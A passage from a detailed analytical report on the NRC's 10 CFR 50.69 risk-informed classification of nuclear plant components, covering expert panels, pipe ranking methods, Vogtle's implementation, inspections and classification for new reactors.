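- disable a basic safety function, such as cooling the core, either directly or by damaging something nearby
- remove the only means that emergency procedures give operators for dealing with an accident
- remove the only means in those procedures of protecting the containment in the long term, monitoring conditions after an accident, or carrying out emergency planning outside the plant
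- prevent a safe shutdown, or affect safety while the reactor is shut down or changing its operating mode
- release enough radioactive material to require measures to protect people outside the plant

These criteria are more specific than those in earlier drafts. In 2002 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that plants would classify a large majority of components without numerical results from a PRA, and that the draft gave panels very little help in making those judgments. In 2004 committee member William Shack was surprised that a later draft never mentioned emergency operating procedures, which two of the final criteria do mention.

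The panel can raise a component to high for any of these reasons, or because of operating experience that the PRA does not reflect. For components that are not safety-related, it mainly checks that the technical basis for the low ranking is adequate.

The panel has less freedom to lower a ranking. It cannot override a high result from the internal-events PRA, a simpler hazard method or the defense-in-depth check. But if it finds that analysts evaluated the component incorrectly, it can ask for a new evaluation, which may produce a low ranking. This lets plants correct mistakes, though a panel under pressure to save money could also use it to seek a lower ranking without good reason. The panel must record its decisions and reasons, so an inspector could check for such misuse.

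The NRC and NEI both wanted panels to seek consensus, but they differed on what to do if that failed. The NRC's Federal Register notice said that the component should rank high, whereas NEI allowed a simple majority to decide. If three members of a five-person panel considered a component unimportant and two disagreed, it would rank high under the NRC's approach and low under NEI's. Regulatory Guide 1.201 endorsed NEI's procedure without commenting on the difference.

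### When the risk model changes

A plant's PRA changes as engineers modify equipment and collect new data, so some components will cross the FV and RAW limits. For these later changes, NEI adds a test of absolute importance, which is the plant's CDF or LERF multiplied by FV or by (RAW − 1). A low-ranked component moves to high only if it exceeds a limit and its absolute importance has risen. The panel must approve any change.

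This avoids penalizing a plant for becoming safer. If the example plant cuts its CDF tenfold without affecting the bypass valve's accident sequences, the valve's FV rises above the limit, as in the earlier comparison of three plants. But the valve still contributes 1 accident in 100 million reactor-years, so it can stay classified as low safety significance.

The same valve would have ranked high if the plant had made the improvement before sorting its components. Two plants with identical equipment and risk models could therefore treat the valve differently, depending only on when each first sorted it.

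## Pipes and other pressure-retaining parts

FV and RAW suit components that have to start, open or close, because these fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Pipes, tanks and valve bodies only have to hold in water or steam. Engineers call such parts passive, and plants sort them by a separate method that begins by assuming the part has ruptured.

Analysts rank a valve by both methods, using FV and RAW for its ability to open and close and the separate method for its metal body. The two results can differ, according to EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025). The ability to open may rank high because one cause could jam several valves at once. The body may rank low because risk models generally do not include several valve bodies bursting at the same time. The plant can then repair the body under lighter rules, but must keep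 the full treatment for everything that makes the valve open.

### Why FV and RAW do not suit pipes

Suppose a pipe ruptures once in 100,000 years, and 1 rupture in 1,000 leads to core damage. The pipe then adds one core damage accident per 100 million reactor-years. If the plant's CDF is 1 in 100,000 per year, the pipe's FV is 0.001, a fifth of the limit. Most pipes would rank low on this measure because they rarely break.

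RAW has the opposite problem, because it would put too many pipes in the high group. Analysts calculate it by setting a failure probability to 1, but a rupture that starts an accident has a yearly frequency, not a probability. They could assume one rupture a year, though that number is arbitrary. This pipe's RAW would then be about 101, and any pipe whose rupture led to core damage in more than 1 in 100,000 cases would exceed the limit of 2.

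Many pipes also have no basic event of their own. A risk model may cover several lengths of pipe with one event, such as a main steam line break. Much of the damage from a rupture happens to other equipment. Water can flood a room or spray an electrical panel, a broken high-pressure pipe can whip into nearby equipment, and a leak can drain a tank that several pumps need. To find these effects, analysts have to know which equipment shares a room with the pipe.

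### The method from Arkansas Nuclear One

For passive parts, NEI 00-04 refers plants to an ASME method, Code Case N-660. But in trials the method put almost all passive equipment in the high group, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025). Entergy modified the method for use in repairs and replacements at the second reactor of its Arkansas Nuclear One plant (ANO-2). The NRC approved Entergy's version in April 2009 and later accepted it for use under 50.69. By July 2025, every plant that had applied to use the rule relied on that version.

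Analysts assume that the part has ruptured, then calculate the chance that core damage follows, called the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), and the conditional large early release probability (CLERP). A part ranks high if its CCDP is above 1 in 10,000 or its CLERP is above 1 in 100,000. Otherwise it ranks medium, low or none. These three ranks all lead to the same further questions, so only a high rank can settle a part's class by itself.

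Entergy's *Relief Request Number EN-20-RR-001* (2020) describes the steps. Suppose the pipe in the example above carries cooling water through the room with emergency pump A, and pump B is in the next room.

1. Analysts divide the piping into segments, each made up of pipe whose rupture would have much the same effects. Here the segment is the stretch inside pump A's room.
2. They consider breaks of different sizes and trace the effects. A large break here stops one of the plant's two cooling-water trains and floods pump A. Suppose it also causes the loss of the main feedwater supply, so that the reactor needs its emergency pumps.
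3. They ask whether anyone could stop the flood. They can count on the operators only if there is an alarm, a written procedure, training, enough time and staff, and a valve that the flood has not disabled. Suppose the operators fail to close the valve in time on 4 occasions in 100, and the water then reaches pump B.
4. They calculate the CCDP. The flood disables pump B in 4 percent of cases, and the pump fails for its own reasons in about 1 percent, which makes roughly 1 in 20. The startup feedpump, the last source of water, fails 1 time in 50. The CCDP is therefore about 1 in 1,000.

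This is ten times the limit, so the segment ranks high and needs no further review. The analysts never used the rupture frequency, so the segment would rank high even if it ruptured only once in a billion years.

If the plant had one more independent source of water that failed 1 time in 100, the CCDP would fall to 1 in 100,000. The segment could then rank low, but only after several more checks. Analysts also rank it with tables based mainly on how much backup equipment is left, and must resolve any disagreement between the tables and the calculation. If no backup is left, the segment ranks high. Analysts then consider shutdowns and external events such as earthquakes, and go through ten conditions much like those the expert panel considers. If the segment fails any condition, it ranks high. Finally, they check for enough margin to cover the uncertainty in their analysis.

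### EPRI's pre-set list

In August 2023, EPRI sent the NRC report 3002025288, which proposes what EPRI calls an "enhanced" method. The NRC staff were not ready to review it. In slides for a meeting the following April, *Sufficiency Gaps Identified in EPRI Report 3002025288* (2024), they asked for "a detailed technical basis" for the method. They accepted the report for review in July 2024, after EPRI added more material.

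The method replaces most of the segment-by-segment work with a list of parts that rank high at any plant. In its final form the list has ten criteria:

- all ASME Class 1 parts (criterion 1)
- certain piping for shutdown cooling and main feedwater, and high-energy piping that passes through the containment wall (2 to 4)
- parts whose rupture would cut off both trains of the plant's path to its ultimate heat sink, the river, lake or other body that finally absorbs its heat (5)
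- tanks and vessels that supply emergency core cooling (6)
- the tank that supplies emergency feedwater, unless there is an independent source (7)
- parts of intermediate cooling systems whose rupture would disable every train (8)
- heat exchangers through which reactor coolant could escape the containment (9)
- other heat exchangers that could disable several systems, if a further evaluation finds them important (10)

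An eleventh criterion uses the plant's own risk model to look for important parts the list missed. A twelfth deals with pipe supports, which generally take the class of the most important part they hold up. Everything else starts out classed as low safety significance.

The plant sorts all its pressure-retaining parts together, as if they formed one system. The NRC staff questioned this because 50.69 does not let an owner pick components out of a system. They accepted it because these parts have only one function to consider, holding pressure. The NRC added that a plant could not treat all its pumps as one system, since a pump's function depends on the system it belongs to.

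Before using the method, a plant must have programs to control corrosion and erosion and a risk model that covers internal flooding. Drains, flood alarms and watertight doors cannot rank low unless analysts show that the results hold without them. In the example, the CCDP would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 if the operators never learned of the flood, so a low ranking for the pipe could depend heavily on one alarm.

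### Rare ruptures with severe consequences

EPRI's eleventh criterion was originally based only on a part's contribution to CDF and LERF, which is the rupture frequency multiplied by the CCDP or CLERP. Two more criteria multiplied that contribution by the CCDP or CLERP again, to give extra weight to severe consequences.

In January 2025 the staff objected that a pipe expected to rupture once in 100 million years could rank low even if every rupture would cause core damage. In actual plant analyses, they had also found flood areas where parts would rank low despite a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) above 1 in 1,000. Once a part was in RISC-3, the plant could repair it with nonmetallic materials that had little operating history, or replace it with lower-quality metal whose failure rate was unknown. The low ranking would thus allow changes that made the rupture frequency it depended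 on unreliable.

The staff offered EPRI two options. It could justify its handling of parts with a CCDP above 1 in 10,000 or a CLERP above 1 in 100,000, or it could require recognized industrial codes for repairing them. EPRI rejected the second option, pointing out that the NRC had decided in 2004 that low-significance parts did not need detailed code requirements. It deleted the two extra criteria, added limits on CCDP and CLERP to the eleventh, and made clear that criteria 5 and 8 cover damage from flooding and spray. The numerical limits now compare as follows:

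| Measure | ANO-2 method: high if above | EPRI's criterion 11: high if above |
|---|---|---|
| CCDP | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| CLERP | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Contribution to CDF, per year | Not used | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Contribution to LERF, per year | Not used | 1 in 10,000,000 |

EPRI's limit on CCDP is a hundred times more lenient than the older one. EPRI argued that one working backup is adequate protection against a rare event, and that a single train of equipment fails about 1 time in 100. It also argued that a failure with severe consequences can still pose little risk, so ranking by consequence alone keeps expensive treatment on parts that hardly affect CDF.

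The change deals with the staff's extreme case, because a pipe whose rupture always causes core damage now ranks high however rarely it breaks. It does much less for parts with a CCDP between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which can rank low unless they are on the pre-set list or contribute enough to CDF or LERF. The cooling-water segment is one of these parts. Criterion 5 does not apply to it because its rupture leaves the plant's other cooling-water train working.

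| Segment | Ruptures per year | CCDP | Contribution to CDF per year | ANO-2 limits | EPRI's criterion 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water pipe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | High | Not high |
| The same pipe, if nobody can stop the flood | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 million | High | High |
| A pipe that breaks often but does less harm | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 | Not high | High |

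The third segment is unusual because a part with a CCDP of 1 in 10,000 or less would have to rupture more than once a century to contribute more than 1 in 1,000,000 to CDF. EPRI's criterion is therefore nearly always the more lenient of the two numerically.

### What the NRC approved

The NRC approved the method on July 15, 2025, mainly because of the pre-set list. NRC staff had compared the list with ANO-2 rankings from several types of reactor. The results agreed closely for Class 2 parts, but the original list could have missed many Class 3 parts that the older method ranked high, all in areas where flooding would have serious consequences. The staff relied on the revised criteria 5 and 8 to correct this, and concluded that the two methods would give similar results.

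The audit found no part that only criterion 11 would have caught. An earlier application from the Palisades plant in Michigan contained one, a set of main steam welds that contributed more than 1 in 1,000,000 to core damage frequency. The NRC therefore accepts criterion 11 only as a backup to the other ten.

EPRI's method is therefore less of a break with the past than its formulas make it seem. EPRI's *Enhanced Passive Categorization Method Flowchart* (2024) explains that the list draws on experience with analyses that assumed failures in many reactor systems. Most of the sorting still depends on the consequences of failure, which analysts worked out at earlier plants, and rupture frequencies matter mainly for the remaining parts.

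The approval formally has no limitations or conditions. The NRC had proposed one limitation and one condition on June 11, 2025, and EPRI offered the same day to write both into its report (Lindeman, 2025, *Proposed Limitations and Conditions to be Contained in the Safety Evaluation*). One required analysts to review the key assumptions and uncertainties in the risk model. The other required each applicant to identify its corrosion and erosion programs and justify any that did not follow the industry guidance EPRI listed.

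The text of the evaluation sets further limits. A plant must use the method as part of the NEI 00-04 process, and its expert panel cannot override a high ranking under any of the first eleven criteria. Owners of reactors licensed after 2018 must show that their designs are similar enough for the list and the industry's rupture rates to apply.

### The unknown rupture rate

Lighter treatment can change how often a pipe breaks, but it has little effect on what happens after the break. A ranking by consequence therefore stays valid when the treatment changes, which is why the NRC considers it conservative. The ranking still depends on some uncertain numbers, such as the chance that operators stop a flood, but these do not depend on who made the pipe or how often anyone inspects it. However, a plant gets no credit for a pipe that is extremely unlikely to break.

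Ranking by contribution gives that credit, and it can tolerate quite large errors. The cooling-water segment would have to rupture a hundred times as often before its contribution to CDF reached EPRI's limit. If a plant had 100 such segments, a tenfold increase in all their rupture rates would add 9 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, just under the limit of 10 that applies to most plants.

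But plant staff would take even longer to notice such an increase than they would with valves. At ten times the original rate, the 100 segments would still have about a 90 percent chance of going a decade without a rupture.

EPRI's method includes the group test from NEI 00-04, with rupture rates multiplied by three. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Audit Report* (2025), EPRI explained that it had taken the factor from active equipment by analogy. The NRC staff also asked for industry data on how failure rates had changed for passive parts already in RISC-3. In the final evaluation, the NRC still found no technical basis for estimating how much more often pipes would fail once a plant replaced the ASME code's repair and inspection rules with its own program.

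The NRC accepted the factor of three for this method because it expects most repairs to be "like-for-like", where the plant buys the same physical part without the nuclear paperwork. Such parts should break about as rarely as the old ones. The staff also estimated that most plants would stay within the risk limits even if their flooding risk tripled, and decided the method would be acceptable without the group test. They declined to approve the factor for passive parts in general, particularly for changes with little failure data.

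## Vogtle and the fleet: the record since 2004

When the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.69 in November 2004, it expected four plants to apply, one a year. The first approval came ten years later, for Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Burke County, Georgia. The South Texas plant was already sorting components, but under its own exemption.

### Why adoption was slow

According to EPRI, pilot plants had begun to sort components by January 2006. Surry had preliminary results for its charging system, and Wolf Creek had them for control building ventilation and containment spray. Neither plant was the first to get a license amendment.

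Nobody seems to have studied why owners held back, but several obstacles are clear. One was the work of building risk models. Plants that used simpler methods for fires and earthquakes got less relief, and in 2006 the NRC had not yet endorsed standards for the additional PRAs. The standard the agency later endorsed for internal events and other hazards dates from 2009, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2014), which contains the first approval and the staff's reasons for it.

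At a public meeting in January 2017, NRC staff still had concerns about plants that used a simpler method (a seismic margin analysis or a fire-induced vulnerability evaluation) in place of a PRA, according to The National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission License Amendment Requests Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.69*. They also doubted that the questions for expert panels were clear and rigorous enough. Industry representatives promised written guidance on the questions and invited the staff to watch panels at work.

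Owners also had a reason to let another plant go first. The NRC expected the Vogtle pilot to take about two years and planned to put its lessons into guidance before other plants applied. Owners lost little by waiting, since much of the saving comes only when a part needs replacing.

How to treat RISC-3 components was also uncertain. EPRI said the rule's requirements were meant to mirror the controls that plants already used on ordinary equipment, and it expected each owner to work out the details. But the NRC had warned in 2004 that industrial practices varied too widely to be enough on their own. An owner who followed EPRI's reading could buy hundreds of parts and then have an inspector reject the basis for them.

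An undated draft of the NRC's inspection procedure *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* suggested that owners could achieve the necessary reliability by using consensus standards, such as ASME's. In margin comments, a reviewer objected that nothing in the rule required or even suggested codes and standards, and that owners should decide for themselves what gave reasonable confidence. The reviewer added that reliability might have played no part in a component's ranking. For example, the failure of a normally closed 3/8-inch vent valve would not significantly affect risk even during a design-basis accident. That is a fair point, but the rule still requires every RISC-3 component to be able to perform its safety-related function, even if its failure would have little effect on risk.

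The question was still open among users in 2019. In the presentation *Applying 10 CFR50.69 to Nuclear Procurement*, Wysor and Lee (2019), two employees of Vogtle's operator, put "defining reasonable confidence" first on their list of challenges. They argued that the rule would have no real benefit if the industry treated reasonable confidence as nearly the same as the traditional standard of reasonable assurance.

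### The Vogtle application

Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, wrote to the NRC about a pilot in December 2010, and the agency granted the plant pilot status in June 2011. NRC staff watched the plant's expert panel deliberate that November. Southern applied for the license amendment on August 31, 2012, and supplemented its application six times. The NRC approved the amendment on December 17, 2014, four years after Southern's first letter.

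Southern developed its procedures by sorting three systems as a trial:

- the chemical and volume control system, which adjusts the amount and chemistry of the reactor coolant
- the containment spray system, which sprays water inside the containment to cool it after an accident
- the radiation monitoring system

The plant used probabilistic risk assessments for internal events and fire, and simpler methods for earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown. The approval covers only this combination of methods.

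The review led to seven changes or commitments that Southern had to complete before sorting more systems. One corrected the order of ranking. NEI 00-04 ranks components by risk before functions, but Southern had ranked functions first, using the panel's questions, and had not revised a function's rank when the risk model later ranked one of its components high.

Suppose "inject water" falls in the low group based on the panel's questions, but the PRA then ranks the injection pump high. Under NEI 00-04, the valves and instruments that help the pump inject water also become candidates for high. Under Southern's original process, the valves could have stayed low. The NRC staff noticed that Southern's process would leave more components in the low group than the endorsed method, and Southern agreed to change it.

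Southern also corrected how the panel decided whether a function had a backup. Two of the panel's questions are about whether a function is the "sole means" of doing something important in an emergency. After watching the panel, the staff asked how it decided that another means existed. Southern agreed to count an alternative only if it was in the plant's written procedures and in the training of licensed operators, so the panel could no longer count an improvised one that an experienced engineer happened to know about.

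The staff also examined how Southern handled criticisms from a 2009 peer review of its internal-events PRA. The reviewers found that the model assumed a successful response to every flood 30 minutes after it began. Southern replied that the current model relied on operators in only two flood scenarios caused by broken pipes, with a 1-in-10 chance that they would fail. The model also omitted common-cause failures of the pumps in two cooling systems that were not safety-related. Southern used engineering judgment and test calculations to show that the omission hardly affected the results, and the staff accepted this.

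Vogtle's experience supports the NRC's 2004 decision to review each plant's method in advance, which NEI had opposed. The mistake about functions would have biased the sorting of every later system toward low significance. An inspector who arrived after the plant had sorted several systems might also have found it, but by then the plant could have bought parts based on the wrong rankings.

### Seven systems in three years

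Anderson (2014), a risk assessment manager at NEI, wrote after the approval that Vogtle's staff had spent over two years on program development and training and were well placed to begin. According to Wysor and Lee, they then sorted seven systems:

| System | Date sorted |
|---|---|
| Containment spray | May 2015 |
| Radiation monitoring | June 2015 |
| Component cooling water | May 2017 |
| Essential chilled water | June 2017 |
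| Chemical and volume control | September 2017 |
| Plant safety monitoring | March 2018 |
| Nuclear instrumentation | March 2018 |

The NRC's 2004 cost analysis assumed a plant would sort twelve systems in three years. Vogtle finished seven in about that time, and it had already practiced on three of them. Nearly two years passed between the second system and the third.

About 70 percent of the safety-related components in these systems were classified as RISC-3, slightly below the 76 percent that Wysor and Lee reported for South Texas. They did not give counts for the four classes at Vogtle or say how many non-safety-related components moved up to RISC-2 there. Finding previously neglected equipment was half of the original argument for the rule, but the published results show only how much equipment became eligible for relief.

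A component ranked low keeps its old treatment until someone rewrites a test schedule or a purchase order. Southern set up a team to make these changes at Vogtle in April 2019, more than four years after the approval. The team included specialists in risk, operations, design, purchasing and other areas. The company called its approach cautious and chose a chilled water pump as an early project to learn from.

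### Buying a commercial part

Vogtle's process starts with the maintenance schedule. Staff look through planned work for parts that will go into RISC-3 positions, then screen them for existing stock, possible savings, availability and engineering effort. For a promising part, an engineer identifies the characteristics that matter, such as its material or pressure rating, and documents how the plant will reach reasonable confidence in it. Purchasing then changes as follows:

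| | Safety-related purchase | RISC-3 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's quality program | Meets Appendix B | Commercial controls, plus any parts of Appendix B that still matter for the item |
| Main basis for accepting the part | Southern's audit of the supplier | One or more of: tests or inspections, supplier documents, product history |
| Check on delivery | Nuclear quality certificate and physical inspection | Part number, markings, color and quantity, plus controls against counterfeits |
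| Fracture toughness | Original requirement | Original requirement |

The phrase "one or more" gives the engineer wide discretion. A record of good service in chemical plants may be strong evidence that a small drain valve will hold pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that an electric motor will run in accident steam. Wysor and Lee expected most early opportunities to be in mechanical parts such as valves, fittings and pumps. They thought electrical parts would be harder because they are complex, must meet earthquake and environmental requirements, and connect to high-significance systems.

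Southern's own figures show large differences in price:

| Item | Safety-related | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Essential chilled water pump | About $200,000 | $39,420 to $42,020 |
| One-inch vent valve | About $23,000 | $1,918 |
| One-inch drain valve | $20,414 | $1,556 |

The commercial pump would also arrive in 12 to 19 weeks instead of about 38. The pump needed about 20 hours of engineering work, and the vent valve needed about 10. Even at $200 an hour, the engineering for the pump would cost about $4,000, compared with a saving of about $160,000.

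These are a utility's examples of good candidates, so they do not show how much the whole program saved. The NRC's 2004 analysis used an industry estimate that a two-reactor site would save $2.2 million a year. To save that much on purchases alone, Vogtle would have to buy about 14 such pumps or more than 100 such valves every year. This comparison is somewhat harsh because the estimate also counted savings outside purchasing.

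Wysor and Lee were frank about the costs that reduce the savings:

- Tests by an outside laboratory can cost as much as the cheaper part saves.
- If the same item serves in both RISC-1 and RISC-3 positions, the warehouse may have to stock two versions.
- The plant has to decide whether to use up or sell off its existing safety-related stock.
- If a later review moves a position back to RISC-1, the commercial part in it becomes a problem.

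They also asked what would happen to suppliers with nuclear quality programs if plants bought fewer safety-related parts. Some might drop the business, which would make unique parts for RISC-1 equipment harder to get. A plant's own savings figures would not include this effect, because it would fall on every plant that still needed those parts.

### Approval and use across the fleet

After Vogtle's approval, Anderson reported that the industry expected several more plants to follow. The larger push came in 2017, when NEI's *EB 17-09*, an industry "efficiency bulletin", called for every site to apply for a license amendment in a coordinated effort. The industry drafted a standard application to speed up the reviews. NRC staff thought they could complete each review within a year, but according to The National Law Review, they asked the industry to "meter" its applications so that dozens would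 not arrive at once.

In December 2014, two reactors had approval, both at Vogtle. There seems to be no readily available, dated public tally of approvals since then. The "dozens" of 2017 were applications that the NRC was preparing for, so they can't be used as a count of approvals.

A count of approvals would also reveal little about how much plants use the rule, because owners do not have to return to the NRC with the results for each system. Plants must update their safety reports when they use the rule, so the information exists, but someone would have to collect it plant by plant. In December 2014, for example, Vogtle had two approved reactors but had not yet sorted a system under its new license. By April 2018 it had sorted seven, but the team that would apply the lighter treatment did not yet exist.

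The industry treated applying and implementing as separate tasks. A second bulletin, NEI's *EB 17-16*, set up a coordinated effort on implementation. Owners' groups for both main types of US reactor then began working on common purchasing specifications and shared examples, partly so that suppliers would not face a different interpretation of the rule at every plant. Southern planned to extend the program to its Hatch and Farley plants after proving it viable at Vogtle.

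Savings across the fleet are equally unclear. The figures from South Texas and Vogtle come from the plants' owners, and the larger projections come from industry groups. None is an independent comparison of a plant's total costs before and after it adopted the rule.

### What inspectors check

In 2004 the NRC chose to inspect plants' treatment of RISC-3 components afterward instead of approving it in advance. Its instructions for doing so are in inspection procedure 37060, the NRC's *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021). A team leader and three inspectors carry it out, and the expected effort is 280 hours:

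| Part of the inspection | Hours |
|---|---|
| The plant's written procedures | 90 |
| How the plant sorted and treated three to five systems | 155 |
| How it finds and corrects problems | 5 |
| Whether it updates the sorting as experience accumulates | 30 |

Inspectors check that the plant followed the approved method, sorted whole systems, staffed its panel properly, and repeated the group test before adding each new system. The group test raises the assumed failure rates of low-ranked components. When the panel is split over a component, the procedure follows the NRC's position that the component should rank high, not NEI's majority rule.

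Inspectors first look for RISC-3 component failures that challenged a system's design function and ask whether the lighter treatment contributed. If they find no such case, they choose one to three RISC-3 components in each system, at most 15 in total, and check that the plant applied the planned treatment. South Texas had 13,755 components in this class, so a sample this small could reveal a badly run program but would probably miss an isolated mistake.

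Inspectors look for corrosion, cracks and missing fasteners that nobody has scheduled for repair. They also check that the warehouse keeps commercial and safety-related versions of a part separate, so that workers don't install the commercial one in a RISC-1 position.

The inspection procedure seems to allow too little time for common-cause problems, one of the rule's main dangers. Inspectors must check whether the plant looks for common causes behind RISC-3 problems, but the part of the inspection that includes this task has only five hours. The bad batch of grease in the earlier example would affect many valves while hardly changing any one valve's failure rate, and finding it could require a close reading of repair records from several systems. Inspectors may also come across such evidence during the longer parts of the inspection.

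The check on feedback comes later than the others, usually after the second refueling outage following the sorting. Plants typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, so the check can come three or four years after the sorting. Regional offices do not have to reinspect a program they have already found acceptable.

Public records do not readily show any violation under this procedure, either for a misclassified component or for weak treatment of RISC-3 parts. This is only slight evidence that plants are applying the rule well, because inspection reports are scattered across individual plants and, under the NRC's April 2026 issue-screening manual, inspectors do not routinely document minor violations. A problem with a single low-significance part is especially likely to count as minor.

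### The missing failure data

The most useful evidence would be the failure rates of similar components before and after lighter treatment, but no such comparison for RISC-3 parts appears to be public. As of July 2025, the NRC still had no basis for estimating the change in failure rates for pipes and other passive parts.

The rule makes the data harder for outsiders to see, because plants no longer have to report events or defects that affect only these components. Each owner therefore holds its own test results. The NRC acknowledges in procedure 37060 that linking a particular change in treatment to a change in reliability is difficult. If a valve from a new supplier is tested less often and starts to stick, the cause could be the supplier, the longer test interval, or something else.

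The absence of an accident cannot fill this gap, because the rule permits only increases in risk that are too small to show up in the accident record. Suppose that 50 reactors use the rule for ten years, which makes 500 reactor-years:

| True increase in CDF per reactor-year | Expected extra accidents | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, the limit for most plants | 0.005 | 99.5% |
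| 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit | 0.5 | 61% |

Even if the plants had exceeded the limit by a factor of 100, they would more likely than not have had no extra accident. A fleet of 100 reactors at the limit would have to run for almost 700 years to have an even chance of an extra accident.

Component tests could provide an answer much sooner if plants pooled their results. In the earlier example, one plant with 100 valves averaged about one failure in ten years and could not quickly tell whether the rate had tripled. Twenty such plants would average six failures in three years at the old rate and 18 at the tripled rate. If they agreed to investigate at 12 failures, they would have about a 2 percent chance of a false alarm and about a 95 percent chance of catching the increase.

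Pooled tests would still miss faults that appear only in an earthquake or in hot steam. They would also reveal little until plants had installed enough commercial parts, and Vogtle was only beginning to install them in 2019. But at least for parts that wear out in ordinary service, pooled tests could check the assumption behind the group test, that failure rates will not rise by more than a factor such as 3 to 5.

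### Fewer inspection hours

The NRC has meanwhile been reducing its routine inspections. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress directed the agency to look for ways to improve its oversight, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Some changes took effect on July 1, 2025. For example, inspectors could finish a procedure after examining the minimum number of samples instead of the usual number, and a large engineering inspection went from seven people to six. The same month, NEI asked the agency in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) to go further by eliminating or streamlining baseline inspections, which every plant receives.

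In February 2026 the NRC staff proposed the largest change to the present oversight program since it began in 2000. Together with changes already approved, the proposal would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The baseline program then required 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250.

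The staff justified the cut by the fleet's improved performance:

- Events that came closer than usual to core damage had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years.
- Abrupt reactor shutdowns since 2020 were running at about half the rate of the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance had averaged about 70 percent fewer per year since 2015 than in 2000–2014.

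The third trend is the weakest evidence that the fleet as a whole became safer, because the number of findings depends partly on what inspectors look for and how they score it. The NRC staff attributed some of the decline to new scoring thresholds for security, but much of it to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous.

None of the three trends shows whether 50.69 has worked. Much of the improvement came before many plants could have used the rule. Also, a RISC-3 component is by definition one whose individual failure is unlikely to bring a plant close to core damage, so hundreds of these components could become less reliable without affecting the trends.

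The staff also proposed changing the threshold at which inspectors document a problem as more than minor. They stressed that the change would affect only findings of very low safety significance and that plants would still have to correct every violation. At least one staff member formally disagreed, but the NRC kept the objection and its reply confidential. If the new threshold is higher, the public record will contain even fewer problems with RISC-3 parts.

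The NRC appears to have adopted at least some of the proposals. The NRC (2026) updated the contents list of its inspection manual on August 28. In that list, the baseline program and many of its procedures are dated May 1, 2026, and the screening instructions are dated April 30. These dates fit an approval in the spring, but the list does not give inspection hours, so it cannot confirm the full 38 percent.

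Procedure 37060 is still on the list, in a version from October 2022. It belongs to a separate program of special and infrequent inspections, so the proposed cut to baseline hours would not directly shorten it. The cut could matter more indirectly, because baseline inspectors see leaking valves, failed tests and repeated repairs throughout the year, while a 37060 team may visit only once or twice. The staff planned to keep at least two resident inspectors at every site, which would preserve much of this daily contact, but they also planned to spend less time on lower-risk areas with a good record.

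That is a sensible way to divide limited inspection time, but the same low ranking that lets a plant test a component less under 50.69 can also lead the NRC to inspect it less. The group test allows for a higher failure rate and relies on someone noticing if the real rate exceeds it. When the NRC inspects less, that depends more on the plant's own monitoring, whose results the public cannot see.

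## Classification for new reactors and the rule changes of 2026

10 CFR 50.69 kept the existing legal class of "safety-related" components. A plant could show that a safety-related valve mattered little to safety, but the valve stayed in that class, so the NRC created RISC-3 for such components. Designers of new reactors can instead use a risk assessment from the start to decide which components to classify as safety-related.

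### Three classes and a dose target

Southern Company, whose subsidiary operates Vogtle, led the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry effort to develop such a method, with support from the US Department of Energy. NEI published the method in 2019 as the guideline NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it the following year. The guideline applies to reactors that use a coolant other than ordinary water, such as helium, liquid sodium or molten salt.

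CDF is a poor measure for some of these designs. In certain molten salt reactors the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" has no clear meaning. NEI 18-04 therefore uses the radiation dose that an accident would give someone at the site boundary over 30 days. Analysts estimate the frequency and dose of each accident sequence and compare them with a target that is the same for every plant:

| Frequency of the sequence, per plant-year | Highest dose the target allows |
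|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 rem |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 750 rem |

Between these points, the permitted dose rises as accidents become rarer. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources, while a sudden dose of 750 rem would probably be fatal.

Designers then sort components into three classes:

- **Safety-related:** the components they choose to perform the functions that keep design-basis events within the target. These components alone must be enough to keep the dose from a design-basis accident within the legal limits, even under pessimistic assumptions.
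- **Non-safety-related with special treatment:** other components that are significant to risk or necessary for defense in depth.
- **Non-safety-related with no special treatment:** everything else.

Suppose a helium-cooled reactor can lose its heat through a main cooling loop, a smaller shutdown loop, or air-cooled panels that need no power. The designers might classify the panels as safety-related. If the shutdown loop matters to risk or defense in depth, it gets special treatment. The main loop might get no special treatment, even though it cools the reactor every day.

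RISC-3 has no counterpart here, because every safety-related component counts as safety-significant. If a component isn't needed for a required safety function, the designer can leave it out of the safety-related class, so nobody has to decide what "reasonable confidence" means for it.

Under NEI 18-04, a component is significant to risk if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the plant needs the component to keep every accident sequence within the target. This resembles RAW, because analysts consider what would happen without the component. The second, which resembles FV, is that the risk from accidents involving the component's failure exceeds 1 percent of a fixed limit on the plant's total risk. For example, the limit on the average nearby resident's risk of early death from an accident is 500 in a billion per year, so the cut-off for a component is 5 in a billion.

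### Halving a plant's risk

FV is a share of the plant's own risk, so it can change when the component does not. Suppose accidents at a plant give the average nearby resident a 50 in a billion chance of early death each year, and a valve's failure is involved in 0.2 of that 50. The owner then improves fire protection, which halves the total but does not affect the valve's accident sequences:

| | Before | After |
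|---|---|---|
| Total risk, per billion per year | 50 | 25 |
| Risk involving the valve | 0.2 | 0.2 |
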